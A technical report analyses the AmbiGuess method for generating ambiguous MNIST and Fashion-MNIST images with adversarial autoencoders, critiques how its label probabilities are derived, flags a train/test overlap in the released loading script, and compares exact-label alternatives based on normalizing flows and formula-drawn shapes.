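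3. The encoder learns to fool the discriminator, by producing codes that pass for draws from the Gaussians.

The discriminator and the encoder thus pull in opposite directions on the same quantity. Adding the class to the formula that Makhzani and colleagues give for adversarial training, one can write it as

$$\min_{E}\,\max_{Disc}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(z \mid c)}\big[\log Disc(z,c)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim c}\big[\log\big(1 - Disc(E(x),c)\big)\big]$$

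where $E(x)$ is the encoder's code for an image $x$ of class $c$. The discriminator raises the total by giving high scores to draws from the Gaussian and low scores to the encoder's codes. The encoder lowers it by earning high scores for its own codes.

Suppose the encoder places the 7s around $(1,0)$ although their Gaussian is centred on $(3,0)$. The discriminator learns that a code near $(1,0)$ with the label 7 probably comes from the encoder. Training then pushes the encoder to move the 7s to the right until they are scattered around $(3,0)$ with the intended spread and the discriminator does no better than chance. The reconstruction step keeps the encoder from producing random codes, which would match the Gaussian perfectly but leave the decoder unable to reconstruct the images.

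The discriminator needs the class label as well as the code. Without it, the encoder could put half of the 0s and half of the 7s in each cloud, and the overall distribution would still look right. Makhzani and colleagues describe the label as a switch that selects which boundary the discriminator applies.

They tried this with all ten digits and ten Gaussians, using 10,000 labelled and 40,000 unlabelled MNIST images. Each digit formed its own cluster, and position within the cluster reflected handwriting style. In the three clusters they illustrate, upright digits are at the upper left and tilted ones at the lower right. If the two-class encoders in AmbiGuess behave similarly, moving up or down in the space between the clusters should change a blend's style, while moving sideways should make it more like one digit or the other.

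### The empty region in the middle

In the example, the point $(0,0)$ is three standard deviations from the centre of each cloud. If the encoder matches the Gaussians exactly, only 0.13% of the training digits land on the wrong side of the midline, or about 16 of the roughly 12,000 MNIST training images for the two digits. Weiss and colleagues therefore expect few codes around $(0,0)$ and expect images decoded from there to be potentially highly ambiguous.

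Makhzani and colleagues recommend adversarial autoencoders partly because, once the codes match the chosen distribution, any part of that distribution should decode to a meaningful image. In their comparison, a variational autoencoder left patches of the plane to which no digit mapped, while the adversarial one filled the plane without holes. AmbiGuess uses the same technique to keep the region between the two classes empty, then takes its images from that region. The chosen distribution almost never produces codes there, so the assurance that codes decode to meaningful images doesn't extend to them.

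The decoder was trained on very few points from this region, so its output there is mostly an interpolation between what it learned on either side. The output changes gradually, so a 0 must turn into a 7 somewhere along the way. But the halfway image could be a convincing shape that can be read as either digit, or it could fail by being a faint overlay of the two or a blur. The image between 1 and 4 in which some people may see no digit at all is presumably such a failure.

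### How AmbiGuess picks points

Choosing points evenly across the middle region would produce many near-copies, because equal steps in latent space do not change the image equally. In one place, a small step might only thicken a stroke. In another, a step of the same length might open the loop of a 0 and turn its upper edge into the bar of a 7. The reconstruction loss rewards the decoder for rebuilding images, and it doesn't matter for that purpose whether distances between codes match differences between images. For a small step $\Delta$ from the code $z$, the change in the image is roughly

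$$\lVert D(z+\Delta) - D(z) \rVert \approx \lVert J(z)\,\Delta \rVert$$

where $D$ is the decoder and $J(z)$ is its gradient at $z$, a matrix of numbers for how quickly each pixel changes as each of the two code numbers changes. Where the gradient is large, a small area of the plane contains many different images. Where it is small, a large area contains almost the same image throughout.

Weiss and colleagues use the gradient to concentrate on the parts of the plane with more variety. Their procedure for one autoencoder is as follows:

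1. Confine the search to a rectangle between the clusters. Its left and right edges pass through the two cluster centres, and its top and bottom are five standard deviations above and below them.
2. Divide the rectangle into a grid of equal cells and find the centre of each cell.
3. Compute the probabilistic label at each centre, and discard the cell if the gap between the two class probabilities exceeds a limit, $\delta_{max}$.
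4. Give each remaining cell a weight equal to the norm (the overall size) of the decoder's gradient at its centre.
5. Choose a cell at random in proportion to its weight, choose a point uniformly at random within it, and decode that point into an image.
6. Compute the label of the chosen point, and discard the image if its gap exceeds $\delta_{max}$.

If $a_i$ is the centre of cell $i$, its weight and its chance of selection are

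$$w_i = \begin{cases} \lVert J(a_i) \rVert & \text{if the gap at } a_i \text{ is at most } \delta_{max} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad P(i) = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Suppose four cells remain and their gradients have norms of 1, 1, 2 and 6. Uniform sampling would take a quarter of the images from each. Weighted sampling would take 60% from the most varied cell and 10% from each of the two least varied cells.

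Discarding cells in step 3 saves a lot of work. The labels are the discriminator's scores for the two classes, scaled to add up to 1. Weiss and colleagues treat these scores as approximations of the two Gaussian densities. If the approximation were exact, the gap in the example would equal $\tanh(3|x|)$, where $x$ is the horizontal position. A gap of at most 0.25 would then require a point to be within 0.085 of the midline, in a strip 0.17 wide inside a rectangle 6 wide. Without step 3, the final filter would therefore reject about 97% of uniformly chosen points.

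The grid must also be fine because the strip is so narrow. With only six columns, the centres nearest to the midline would be at $x = -0.5$ and $x = 0.5$, where the gap is 0.91, so the procedure would discard every cell. Weiss and colleagues leave the number of cells adjustable. If the discriminator followed the formula exactly, only about nine of the 12,000 training digits would have codes in the strip from which all the test images come. A real discriminator won't follow it exactly, and its strip may be wider, narrower or curved.

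The filter in step 6 is necessary because a cell's centre does not represent every point in it. Some points are less ambiguous than the centre, usually those closer to the nearer cluster, but points on the other side can be more ambiguous. Weiss and colleagues write that points in a cell are less ambiguous than the centre, which is true only of the first group. For the same reason, a cell discarded in step 3 may contain good points near its edge, which the procedure can never pick. A finer grid reduces this loss.

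Fine grids are practical because each code has only two numbers. With 100 divisions per dimension, a two-dimensional latent space has 10,000 cells, while a ten-dimensional one would have $10^{20}$. But two numbers cannot encode much about a person's handwriting.

The gradient in step 4 is the decoder's, and it indicates where the generated images change quickly. It doesn't depend on a classifier, so the method stays independent of uncertainty measures, as intended. But the gradient is a rather crude guide to diversity. Weiss and colleagues measure differences between images by Euclidean distance, and moving a stroke sideways by one pixel can change many pixels while a person still sees the same shape. The procedure also doesn't compare a new image with those it has already drawn, so two cells with large gradients could contain much the same shapes and both get high weights.

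No step checks whether the image still looks like a digit. The label depends only on how the two scores compare, so a blur that is equally unlike both digits can pass. The rectangle's height adds to the risk, because two fifths of the rectangle lies more than three standard deviations above or below the cluster centres, where only about 0.3% of the training codes should fall.

### Twenty autoencoders per pair and two checks

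Weiss and colleagues used this procedure to make one dataset from MNIST and another from Fashion-MNIST. They trained 20 autoencoders for each pair of classes, or 900 per dataset. Training starts from random weights, so autoencoders for the same pair arrange their images differently and produce different blends. This probably makes up for some of the variety that a two-number code can't hold.

They kept an autoencoder only if its discriminator passed two checks. In one, its accuracy at distinguishing the codes of real images from random draws had to be between 0.4 and 0.6, close to chance. An accuracy of 0.8 would mean that the codes had not settled into the intended clusters, and so would 0.2, since reversing every answer would give 0.8. But a discriminator that has learned nothing would also score near 0.5, so such a score is not enough to show that the clusters are in place.

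The other check partly addresses this weakness by requiring the discriminator to give the correct class the higher score for more than 90% of nominal images. A discriminator that had learned nothing about the classes would do so for only about 50%.

For each dataset, Weiss and colleagues used the autoencoders that passed to generate 20,000 training images and 10,000 test images. They set $\delta_{max}$ to 0.4 for training images and 0.25 for test images. An equal split of the test images among the 45 class pairs would have given about 222 per pair.

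The released digits do not look evenly divided among the 45 possible pairs. The *mnist ambiguous* dataset card on Hugging Face shows 100 sample images, and 11 of the pairs are missing from them. If all pairs were equally common and the images were in random order, one would expect about five to be missing. The missing pairs include 4 and 9, 7 and 9, 3 and 5, and 1 and 7, which are among the easiest to confuse in real handwriting.

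The 90% check may explain the gaps. If 4s and 9s overlap when compressed to two numbers, the discriminator will often assign them to the wrong class, and the check will reject that autoencoder. The check could therefore remove the pairs that are most naturally ambiguous. A hundred images are too few to establish this, and some of the gaps may be due to chance or the order of the file. Counting the pairs in the full dataset would show whether they are really missing or rare.

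### The single-class label and the released files

Weiss and colleagues released their code and data in several places. The archived copy, *Replication package for the EMSE paper "Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity"* (2023), has the code and datasets in a file of 7.6 MB, plus 49.4 GB of further material that users do not strictly need to run the code. Most people will probably find it easier to load the datasets from Hugging Face, where each image comes with these fields:

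| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| `image` | The picture, 28 by 28 pixels |
| `p_label` | A probability for each of the ten classes, two of them above zero |
| `text_label` | The same probabilities as text, such as p(3)=0.41, p(7)=0.59 |
| `label` | A single class |
| `is_ambiguous` | Whether the image is one of the generated ones |

The single-class `label` field is easy to misread because it contains the less probable class for 39 of the 100 digits on the card. For example, one image has a probability of 0.62 for 2 and 0.38 for 8, but its `label` is 8.

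The labels look like random draws from the probabilities. Such draws would give the less probable class about 44 times on average for these 100 images, and the observed 39 is well within normal variation. The loading script by Weiss, Gómez and Tonella in *mnist ambiguous* reads the single-class label from a separate stored column instead of computing it from the probabilities, so the draw must have happened before the release.

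Random labels are reasonable for training, as in Ambiguous-MNIST, but in testing they limit the accuracy a classifier can reach. A classifier that knew the exact probabilities and always chose the more probable class would match the single-class label on only about 56% of the images on the card. To test whether a network's probabilities are right, researchers should use `p_label`.

The Hugging Face version of the digits has a more serious problem. Its card lists 10,000 ambiguous training images, half the number in the paper, but the loading script doesn't provide them. Version 0.1.0 of the script reads both the training split and the test split from `mnist-test.csv`, so the training images are the test images.

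The same file goes into `train_mixed`, which combines the ambiguous images with the 60,000 nominal training digits. The card recommends this split for research on aleatoric uncertainty. A network trained on it and evaluated on the test split will be tested on images and labels it has already seen. The ambiguous training images were supposed to familiarise the network with the kind of digits in the test split, but here it can memorise the test digits themselves. The fault is in the loading script, so it doesn't show that Weiss and colleagues' own experiments had the same overlap.

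The fashion dataset also differs from its description. The paper reports 20,000 training images and 10,000 test images, while the card, *Fashion-Mnist-Ambiguous*, lists 10,000 of each. The Hugging Face page that holds the data, mweiss's *fashion_mnist_ambiguous*, has about 9,100 of each. The equal sizes are consistent with the same mistake in the loading script but don't prove it. Comparing the images in the two splits would settle this, and is worth doing before training on one and testing on the other.

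## Where the label probabilities come from

One of the AmbiGuess digits is labelled with a probability of 0.4070048 for 3 and 0.59299517 for 7. The dataset card, *mnist ambiguous*, calls such numbers "Ground-Truth probabilities", but they come from the discriminator, a network that never receives the image and was not trained to distinguish 3s from 7s.

Other methods can label images without a classifier. A normalizing flow assigns an image a density under each class, and the label probabilities can be calculated from these densities. For simple shapes drawn by computer, a formula can set the probabilities. Like the discriminator, these methods avoid the ensemble that labelled Ambiguous-MNIST, but they don't all define the correct probability in the same way.

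### What the discriminator's scores measure

Weiss and colleagues use the discriminator's score $Disc(z,c)$ to approximate $p(z \mid c)$, the density of class $c$'s Gaussian at the code $z$. They then assume both classes are equally common and conclude that $p(z \mid c_1) = p(c_1 \mid z)$.

That conclusion doesn't follow as written. In their example, the clusters are centred on $(-3,0)$ and $(3,0)$. Both densities at $(0,0)$ are 0.0018, but the probability of each class there is 0.5. For equally common classes, Bayes' rule divides each density by the sum of the two. Weiss and colleagues do the same with the scores before using them as labels, so the slip is harmless.

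The assumption that the score approximates a density is more doubtful. This report's argument against it is deduced from the theory of adversarial training, not taken from a published finding.

In the design by Makhzani and colleagues, the discriminator always receives the correct class with each code. It therefore compares draws for 7 with the codes of real 7s, and draws for 3 with the codes of real 3s. It never receives a 3 labelled as a 7, so it isn't trained to detect such errors.

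The best possible discriminator for this task has a known formula, which goes back to *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), the paper that introduced adversarial training of this kind. *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) writes it out. For AmbiGuess it becomes

$$Disc^*(z,c) = \frac{p(z \mid c)}{p(z \mid c) + q(z \mid c)}$$

where $q(z \mid c)$ is the density of the encoder's codes for images of class $c$. The score is a comparison between two densities. In the gap between the clusters it would be roughly proportional to $p(z \mid c)$ if the encoder's codes were spread evenly there and far outnumbered the Gaussian draws, but training pushes the encoder to do the opposite.

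If the encoder succeeds completely, $q$ equals $p$ and the best score is one half for every code and either class. The labels would then always be 0.5 and 0.5, even for a clear 7 in the middle of its cluster.

The discriminators that Weiss and colleagues kept can't have been like this, because each one gave the correct class the higher score for more than 90% of nominal images. Some of the information about the class may come from the encoder's remaining errors. Suppose the encoder gets everything right except the horizontal spread of the clusters, which should be 1. The table shows the label probability that the best possible discriminator would give class 2, where $x$ is the horizontal position, with the midline at 0 and the centre of class 2 at 3.

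| Horizontal spread of the codes | Label for class 2 at $x=0.5$ | Label for class 2 at $x=3$ | Accuracy at distinguishing codes from draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 54% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 53% |
| Label by Bayes' rule | 0.95 | 1.00 | |

With a spread of 0.9, the labels give the wrong class the higher probability. Class 1 codes are then so rare around the centre of class 2 that a code there labelled "class 1" is almost certainly a random draw, and it gets a high score. All three spreads pass the check that the discriminator's accuracy on codes and draws is between 0.4 and 0.6, but 1.0 and 0.9 fail the 90% check.

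A spread of 1.2 passes both checks, but its labels are much too even. The gap between the two class probabilities stays within the test limit of 0.25 up to $x = 0.36$. Some images in the test set would then have a label that gives class 2 a probability of about 0.62, when Bayes' rule gives 0.90 for the chosen Gaussians.

A real discriminator can also retain scores it learned early in training. Before the encoder has arranged the clusters, it may put many 7s on the wrong side, and the discriminator learns to give codes there a low score for class 7. Once the 7s have moved, the discriminator gets almost no examples from that side with the label 7, so the low score may persist. That would help it pass the 90% check, but there is no reason for these old scores to be right halfway between the clusters.

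The discriminator also has little to learn from in the narrow strip that supplies the test images. Only about nine of the 12,000 training digits should have codes there, and random draws are just as rare, though they can be new in every epoch. Makhzani and colleagues note that if an encoder always gives an image the same code, the distribution of codes may not be very smooth, because the dataset is the only source of randomness. A single misplaced digit could therefore lower the scores around it. Elsewhere in the strip, the label depends on how the network happens to interpolate, since the theory places no requirement on the discriminator where there are neither draws nor codes.

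This argument relies on the published descriptions of the training, and the code in *Replication package for the EMSE paper "Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity"* may differ from them. For example, if the package also trains the discriminator to reject codes paired with the wrong class, the scores would contain more information about the class.

The ordinary-looking 0 whose label also gives 1 a high probability is consistent with this explanation. The decoder probably still produced a 0 at a point where the two scores were already close. Weiss and colleagues suggest instead that the faint slanted line inside the 0 misled the discriminator, but the discriminator receives only the code, not the image.

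### The exact label for two Gaussians

The labels don't actually need a network, because Weiss and colleagues chose the Gaussians themselves. In their example, the vertical positions cancel and the ratio of the two densities is

$$\frac{p(z \mid c_2)}{p(z \mid c_1)} = \frac{e^{-(x-3)^2/2}}{e^{-(x+3)^2/2}} = e^{6x}$$

which gives

$$p(c_2 \mid z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-6x}}$$

The probability of class 2 is 0.5 at the midline, 0.65 at $x=0.1$, 0.77 at $x=0.2$ and 0.95 at $x=0.5$. Because it rises this quickly, test images can only come from within 0.085 of the midline, and training images, which have a looser limit, from within 0.141.

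These labels would be exactly right if every digit were generated by drawing a code from one of the two Gaussians and decoding it, and if no two codes decoded to the same image. But fewer than one in a thousand digits generated this way would be ambiguous enough for the test set.

Because the band is so thin, the labels are sensitive to small errors in position. Labels of 0.59 and 0.62, both in the released data, correspond to positions only 0.02 apart. If the encoder had placed both clusters 0.1 too far to the right, a code labelled 0.5 by the formula would really have a probability of 0.65 for class 1, and its image would no longer qualify for the test set. The band also leaves little room for horizontal variation, so most of the differences between images from one autoencoder would have to come from the vertical direction.

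The label probabilities also depend on the distance between the clusters, which is a free choice. Suppose the decoder draws a shape 5% of the way from the midline to the centre of class 2, however far apart the clusters are. With centres at −2 and 2, the formula gives this shape a probability of 0.60 for class 2. With centres at −3 and 3 it gives 0.71, and with centres at −6 and 6 it gives 0.97. The image is the same in all three cases, so at most one of these labels can match what people see in it.

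The formula would remove the discriminator's errors without any drawback, so anyone who builds a new dataset this way should probably use it. It would not fix the 0 with the slanted line, because the training does not require a shape to look evenly split where the two densities are equal.

### Flows with a known error rate

Normalizing flows apply the same idea to whole images. Because a flow is reversible, every image, real or generated, has exactly one code. If $T$ turns codes into images and $q_c$ is the density of codes for class $c$, the change-of-variables formula gives the density of an image as

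$$p(x \mid c) = q_c\big(T^{-1}(x)\big)\,\big|\det J_{T^{-1}}(x)\big|$$

where $x$ now stands for the image and $J_{T^{-1}}(x)$ is a matrix of how quickly each number in the code changes as each pixel changes. The determinant corrects for stretching. Where $T$ doubles the volume of a small region, the same amount of probability has to fill twice the space, so the density halves.

Theisen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality*, used a single flow for all the classes in a dataset and gave each class its own Gaussian, with different centres but the same spread. Since $T$ is the same for every class, the determinant cancels in Bayes' rule, so an image has the same label probabilities as its code.

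Their main interest was the Bayes error, which is the error rate of the best possible classifier. For an image with a label of 0.6 and 0.4, even a perfect classifier that always picks the likelier class is wrong 40% of the time, and the Bayes error is the average of such unavoidable mistakes over all images. Theisen and colleagues proved that a reversible transformation leaves it unchanged, so they could compute it from the Gaussians. For two equally common classes with centres $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes the spread, it is

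$$\mathcal{E} = 1 - \Phi\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\left\lVert \Sigma^{-1/2}(\mu_1-\mu_2)\right\rVert\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With more classes there is no such simple formula, and they used numerical integration instead.

One can also control how ambiguous the images are by multiplying $\Sigma$ by $\tau^2$, where $\tau$ is called the temperature. Raising the temperature widens the clusters without moving their centres, so they overlap more. In the example with centres at −3 and 3, the Bayes error is 0.13% at a temperature of 1, 6.7% at 2 and 15.9% at 3. The share of images with a gap of at most 0.25 rises from 0.08% at a temperature of 1 to 4.4% at 2. Theisen and colleagues proved that the Bayes error never falls as the temperature rises, so one can search for the temperature that gives a desired error. AmbiGuess picks out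 rare images from between the clusters, whereas a higher temperature makes ambiguous images more common throughout the dataset. The labels stay exact for the new distribution.

Theisen and colleagues generated versions of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST at several temperatures and trained a network on each, using 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. The networks came close to the Bayes error on the easier versions, with temperatures below 1 for MNIST and below 0.5 for Fashion-MNIST. The gap was much larger at temperatures above 1.5 for MNIST and above 1 for Fashion-MNIST, so a good part of the networks' errors on these more ambiguous versions was avoidable. Nobody could measure this on an ordinary dataset, because its Bayes error is unknown.

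Theisen and colleagues trained these flows partly to support classification, adding a penalty for failing to predict the class from one of the flow's inner layers. The penalty doesn't make the labels wrong for the generated images, but it may have affected how much the classes overlap.

### Exact probabilities on photographs

Khorasani and colleagues applied the method to larger images with a newer type of flow, TarFlow. They trained a separate flow for each class, so the determinants no longer cancel, but each flow computes its own determinant and Bayes' rule still gives exact label probabilities. The Bayes error is 0.23% on the animal faces (AFHQ) and 4.031% on ImageNet-64, which has photographs of 64 by 64 pixels in up to 1,000 classes. The average entropy of the labels is 0.012 on AFHQ and 0.10 on ImageNet-64.

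With exact labels one can split a classifier's loss into a part it can't avoid and a part it can. The usual loss is cross-entropy, and its average over images is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[H(p(c \mid x))\big] + \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(c \mid x)\,\Vert\,\hat{p}(c \mid x)\big)\big]$$

where $p$ is the exact label and $\hat{p}$ is the network's output. The first term is the average entropy of the labels, which Khorasani and colleagues call aleatoric. The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the output is from the label, and they call it epistemic. If the label is 0.5 and 0.5 and a network returns 0.9 and 0.1, the cross-entropy is 1.20, of which 0.69 is unavoidable and 0.51 is the network's fault. The epistemic term here covers every departure from the correct probabilities, including those due to a small network or poor training, and not only what more data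 would fix.

Khorasani and colleagues measured the epistemic error as they increased the number of training images from AFHQ's flows. For ResNet-18, a convolutional network, it fell from 0.160 with 100 images to 0.026 with 40,000. For ViT-B-16, a vision transformer, it only fell from 0.131 to 0.117. They conclude that the total loss can seem to level off while a network is still improving, because the unavoidable part dominates the total. But the unavoidable part doesn't dominate in these AFHQ figures. It is 0.012, which is less than half of ResNet-18's epistemic error with 40,000 images and about a tenth of the transformer's.

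Exact labels are also useful for training. Networks trained on the probabilities were more accurate than those trained on single classes at four of five dataset sizes, by up to about one percentage point. Their expected calibration error, the average difference between a network's confidence and its accuracy, was 0.018.

Khorasani and colleagues also tested, as Mukhoti and colleagues had earlier, how to choose training images without wasting labels on ambiguous ones. On ImageNet-64, choosing images by the exact epistemic error gave a 1.6 times larger gain in accuracy than choosing them by the entropy of the network's output, for the same number of labels. Nobody can use this method in practice, because it needs the correct probabilities before asking for the label, but the result shows how much perfectly separating the two kinds of uncertainty could help.

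### Exact in which world?

A flow's label probabilities are exact only for its own distribution of synthetic images. If the flow makes cats and dogs overlap more than they do in real photographs, these probabilities will be too close to equal, and applying Bayes' rule won't reveal the mistake.

The results of Theisen and colleagues show that a flow's Bayes error can be higher than that of the real images. For six of their eleven datasets, the best published classifier had a lower error on the real images than the flow's Bayes error, and no classifier can beat the true Bayes error except by luck on a finite test set. Some of the differences are small enough to be chance, such as 3.09% against 3.36% on Fashion-MNIST. But on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, the best classifier had an error of 0.3%, while the flow's Bayes error was 2.46%. The classifier therefore made about 30 mistakes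 per 10,000 images, where the flow's Bayes error implies at least about 246.

Theisen and colleagues suspect that the flows for the colour photographs had too few training images. They consider their estimates useful for ranking datasets by difficulty, and the ranking agrees fairly well with the performance of real classifiers. They also acknowledge that there is no obvious way to tell how close a flow's Bayes error is to the true one.

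Flows can also err in the other direction, and this happens easily with large images. An AFHQ image contains 196,608 numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. If one class's flow assigns just 0.0001 more log-density per number than another's, the differences add up to odds of hundreds of millions to one. A faint texture in the background could therefore push a face's label almost entirely to "cat", even when a person would hesitate. This may be one reason why the AFHQ labels have so little entropy. Khorasani and colleagues report that small changes to an image hardly affect its label, which rules out rounding errors as a serious problem, but labels with probabilities close to 0 or 1 would also pass that test.

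Khorasani and colleagues answer the objection by saying that what they measure is separate from nature's own Bayes error, about which they make no claim. They argue that the phenomena they found are "properties of the models and metrics, not the data source". This is a good defence of some uses. Suppose a network trains on images from the flows, and a supervisor then gives low scores to images with label probabilities near 0.5 and 0.5. The supervisor has failed to detect ambiguity in the data the network learned from, whether or not such animals exist.

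The defence is less convincing for comparisons between networks, because the paper's own results change with the data source. The epistemic error of ConvNeXt, another convolutional network, fell about ten times as fast on AFHQ as on ImageNet-64, measured by the exponent of the fitted curve. MobileNetV3 improved fastest on AFHQ, but on ImageNet-64 its error rose for a while as the training set grew. The defence also doesn't show that the labels indicate what people would see in the images.

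### Shapes drawn to a formula

A program can draw the images without a learned generator. *Is one annotation enough?* (Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues, 2022) includes a dataset made this way in a benchmark that otherwise consists of real images with several human annotations each. Every image shows one red, green or blue circle or ellipse on a black background, at a random position and size. The combinations of colour and shape give six classes, such as "red circle" and "blue ellipse".

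The ambiguous images lie between these classes. On the colour wheel, pure red has a hue of 0, green 120 and blue 240. A circle has an axis ratio (length divided by width) of 1, and the clear ellipses have a ratio of 2. Schmarje and colleagues drew 6,000 clear images and 9,000 with a random hue and axis ratio, then calculated the label probabilities from the hue and axis ratio.

For a shape with a hue of 60 and a ratio of 1.3, the hue is halfway between red and green, so each colour gets 0.5. The ratio is three tenths of the way from circle to ellipse, so linear interpolation gives 0.7 for circle and 0.3 for ellipse. Multiplying the two gives this label:

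| | Circle | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Green | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Blue | 0 | 0 |

The paper gives different values for the same example. It assigns 0.3 to circle and 0.7 to ellipse, and its final label gives green's share to blue. These are probably errors in the text, but the circle and ellipse values could also be swapped in the data. Anyone using the dataset can check this by seeing whether nearly round shapes have mostly "circle" labels.

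To match the rest of the benchmark, Schmarje and colleagues drew 100 simulated annotations per image from the calculated probabilities instead of using those probabilities directly as labels. This reintroduces some random error, so a true probability of 0.5 will typically come out between 0.45 and 0.55. That is precise enough for most tests, but it is odd to give up precision when the exact value was available.

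Knowing an image's label distribution allows tests that aren't possible with a single correct class. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) used the shapes to test conformal prediction in *probly*, a software package for measuring uncertainty. This method returns a set of classes that should contain the right answer with a chosen probability, here 90%. For the shape in the table, a set with both circles and one ellipse has a total probability of only 0.85, so the set must include all four possible classes. If the dataset gave this image only one label, such as "red circle", the smaller set would look correct.

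The four versions of the method that Hofman and colleagues tested covered the right answer about 90% of the time on average, but they reached 90% for only 61% to 64% of individual images. Coverage above 90% on clear shapes offset coverage below 90% on ambiguous ones. Part of the shortfall may come from the simulated annotations, since an image whose set covers exactly 90% can fall just below that by chance, but chance is unlikely to account for a shortfall on more than a third of the images.

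Labels from a formula are more independent than the other two kinds. They aren't affected by a network's mistakes or by gaps in a training set, and anyone can recalculate them. They are also correct by definition as long as all the annotations are simulated, because a network trained on those annotations should learn exactly these probabilities.

People might well disagree with these probabilities, though. A hue of 60 is yellow, and someone asked to label a yellow circle as red, green or blue will probably object that it is none of these. The image may then be invalid instead of ambiguous under the definition of true ambiguity. Most people would probably also call a shape an ellipse if it is 30% longer than it is wide, whereas the formula gives "circle" the higher probability.

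The same difficulty would arise with digits. A program could use smooth curves, as DeepJanus does, to draw a 3 whose left side gradually closes until it becomes an 8. The program could report the exact width of the opening, but deciding which width deserves a label of 0.5 for 3 and 0.5 for 8 would require asking people whether they see a 3 or an 8.

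## How networks are used to check that the images are ambiguous

To check that the AmbiGuess images are ambiguous, Weiss and colleagues trained several classifiers, measured how those classifiers divided their probability between the classes, and then looked through a sample of the images. They did not ask outside annotators whether the images look like two classes at once.

### Four measurements

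They calculated four numbers for each set of test images:

- Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the network gives the correct class the highest probability. It should be low for ambiguous images.
- Top-2 accuracy is the share for which the correct class is one of the network's two likeliest. Ideally it is 1, even for ambiguous images.
- Top-pair accuracy, which Weiss and colleagues introduced, is the share for which the network's two likeliest classes are exactly the two classes in the label.
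- Mean softmax entropy is the average entropy of the network's outputs.

The table shows four of the seven rows that Weiss and colleagues use to explain top-pair accuracy. There are five classes, numbered 0 to 4, and the more likely class in the label counts as correct.

| Label | Network's two highest outputs | Top-1 | Top-2 | Top-pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 for 1, 0.60 for 3 | 0.45 for 1, 0.25 for 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
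| 0.45 for 0, 0.55 for 2 | 0.45 for 1, 0.40 for 0 | No | No | No |
| 0.30 for 1, 0.70 for 3 | 0.60 for 1, 0.20 for 2 | No | No | No |
| 0.20 for 0, 0.80 for 3 | 0.60 for 3, 0.30 for 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Order within the pair doesn't matter, so the top row is a match even though the network's most probable class is 1 and the label's is 3. Two of these four rows match, as do five of the original seven, so top-pair accuracy over the seven is 0.71. Top-pair accuracy can't exceed top-2 accuracy, because a matching pair includes the correct class. With ten classes there are 45 possible pairs, so random guessing would give a top-pair accuracy of about 0.02.

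### Training with and without ambiguous images

Weiss and colleagues used four architectures: a small convolutional network, a fully connected network, and two much deeper ones, DenseNet and ResNet-50. They trained each in two ways. Clean training used only nominal images, and mixed training added ambiguous ones from the same generator as the test images. Since mixed training includes images like the test images, most of the uncertainty that remains should come from ambiguity rather than unfamiliarity.

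These are the results on ambiguous test images, averaged over the four architectures:

| Test images | Training | Top-1 | Top-2 | Top-pair | Mean entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbiGuess digits | Mixed | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.22 |
| AmbiGuess digits | Clean | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| AmbiGuess fashion | Mixed | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 1.33 |
| AmbiGuess fashion | Clean | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 1.05 |
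| Ambiguous-MNIST | Mixed | 0.72 | 0.91 | Not calculable | 0.88 |
| Ambiguous-MNIST | Clean | 0.65 | 0.85 | Not calculable | 0.68 |

On nominal images, top-1 accuracy was 0.97 for digits and 0.88 for fashion, and mean entropy was at most 0.15 for digits and 0.35 for fashion. Weiss and colleagues couldn't calculate top-pair accuracy for Ambiguous-MNIST because 37% of its images are labelled with only one class, so they have no pair to match.

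### An accuracy near one half

Whether a top-1 accuracy of 0.53 is good depends on which of the two classes counts as correct. Weiss and colleagues describe the correct class as the one with the higher probability. A network that had learned the labels perfectly would then score 1, since it would pick the likelier class even when the label's probabilities were 0.51 and 0.49. A score of 0.53 would count against the labels, because the networks would nearly always find the right two classes but would do little better than chance at picking the likelier one.

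The released files, however, give each image a single class that looks like a random draw from its probabilities. If Weiss and colleagues scored the networks against that class, a perfect network would reach only about 0.56, and choosing at random between the two right classes would give 0.50. A score of 0.53 is then roughly what to expect from networks that pick the more probable class for three images in four.

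The random draw seems to fit the results better. The fully connected network classifies 91% of nominal digits correctly and the other three 99%, yet all four score 0.53 or 0.54 on the ambiguous digits. If the more likely class were the target, the three better networks should have scored higher, unless the small differences within the labels are noise that no network can learn.

A low top-1 accuracy is weak evidence of ambiguity by itself, because wrong labels lower it too. Mislabelling half of a set of unambiguous digits will also give about 0.5. A low top-1 accuracy combined with a top-2 accuracy of 0.98 is more informative, because the reference class is then nearly always one of the network's two most likely classes.

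Weiss and colleagues take the higher top-1 accuracy on Ambiguous-MNIST as a sign that this dataset is less ambiguous than their own. This is true of the dataset as a whole, but the 37% of its images with single-class labels could account for nearly all of the difference. If the networks got all of those right, they would need an accuracy of only 0.56 on the rest to average 0.72. The images with split labels may therefore be about as ambiguous as those from AmbiGuess.

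The gap in top-2 accuracy, 0.91 against 0.98, may also be partly due to the labels. An AmbiGuess label never includes more than two classes, but the ensemble behind Ambiguous-MNIST can give some probability to a third digit, which is then sometimes drawn at random as the label.

### What a trained network can learn from a faint line

The top-pair accuracy of 0.95 is the strongest of the four results. It is far above the 0.02 expected from guessing, and it doesn't depend on which single class counts as correct. But the training and test images come from the same decoders, so the networks could learn what each decoder's blends look like from 20,000 labelled examples.

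Suppose someone adds a small grey dot to the corner of some plain 3s and labels them half 3 and half 8. A network trained on these images would learn to predict "3 or 8" for a 3 with a dot, and its top-pair accuracy on new dotted 3s would be close to 1, even though nobody would see an 8 in them.

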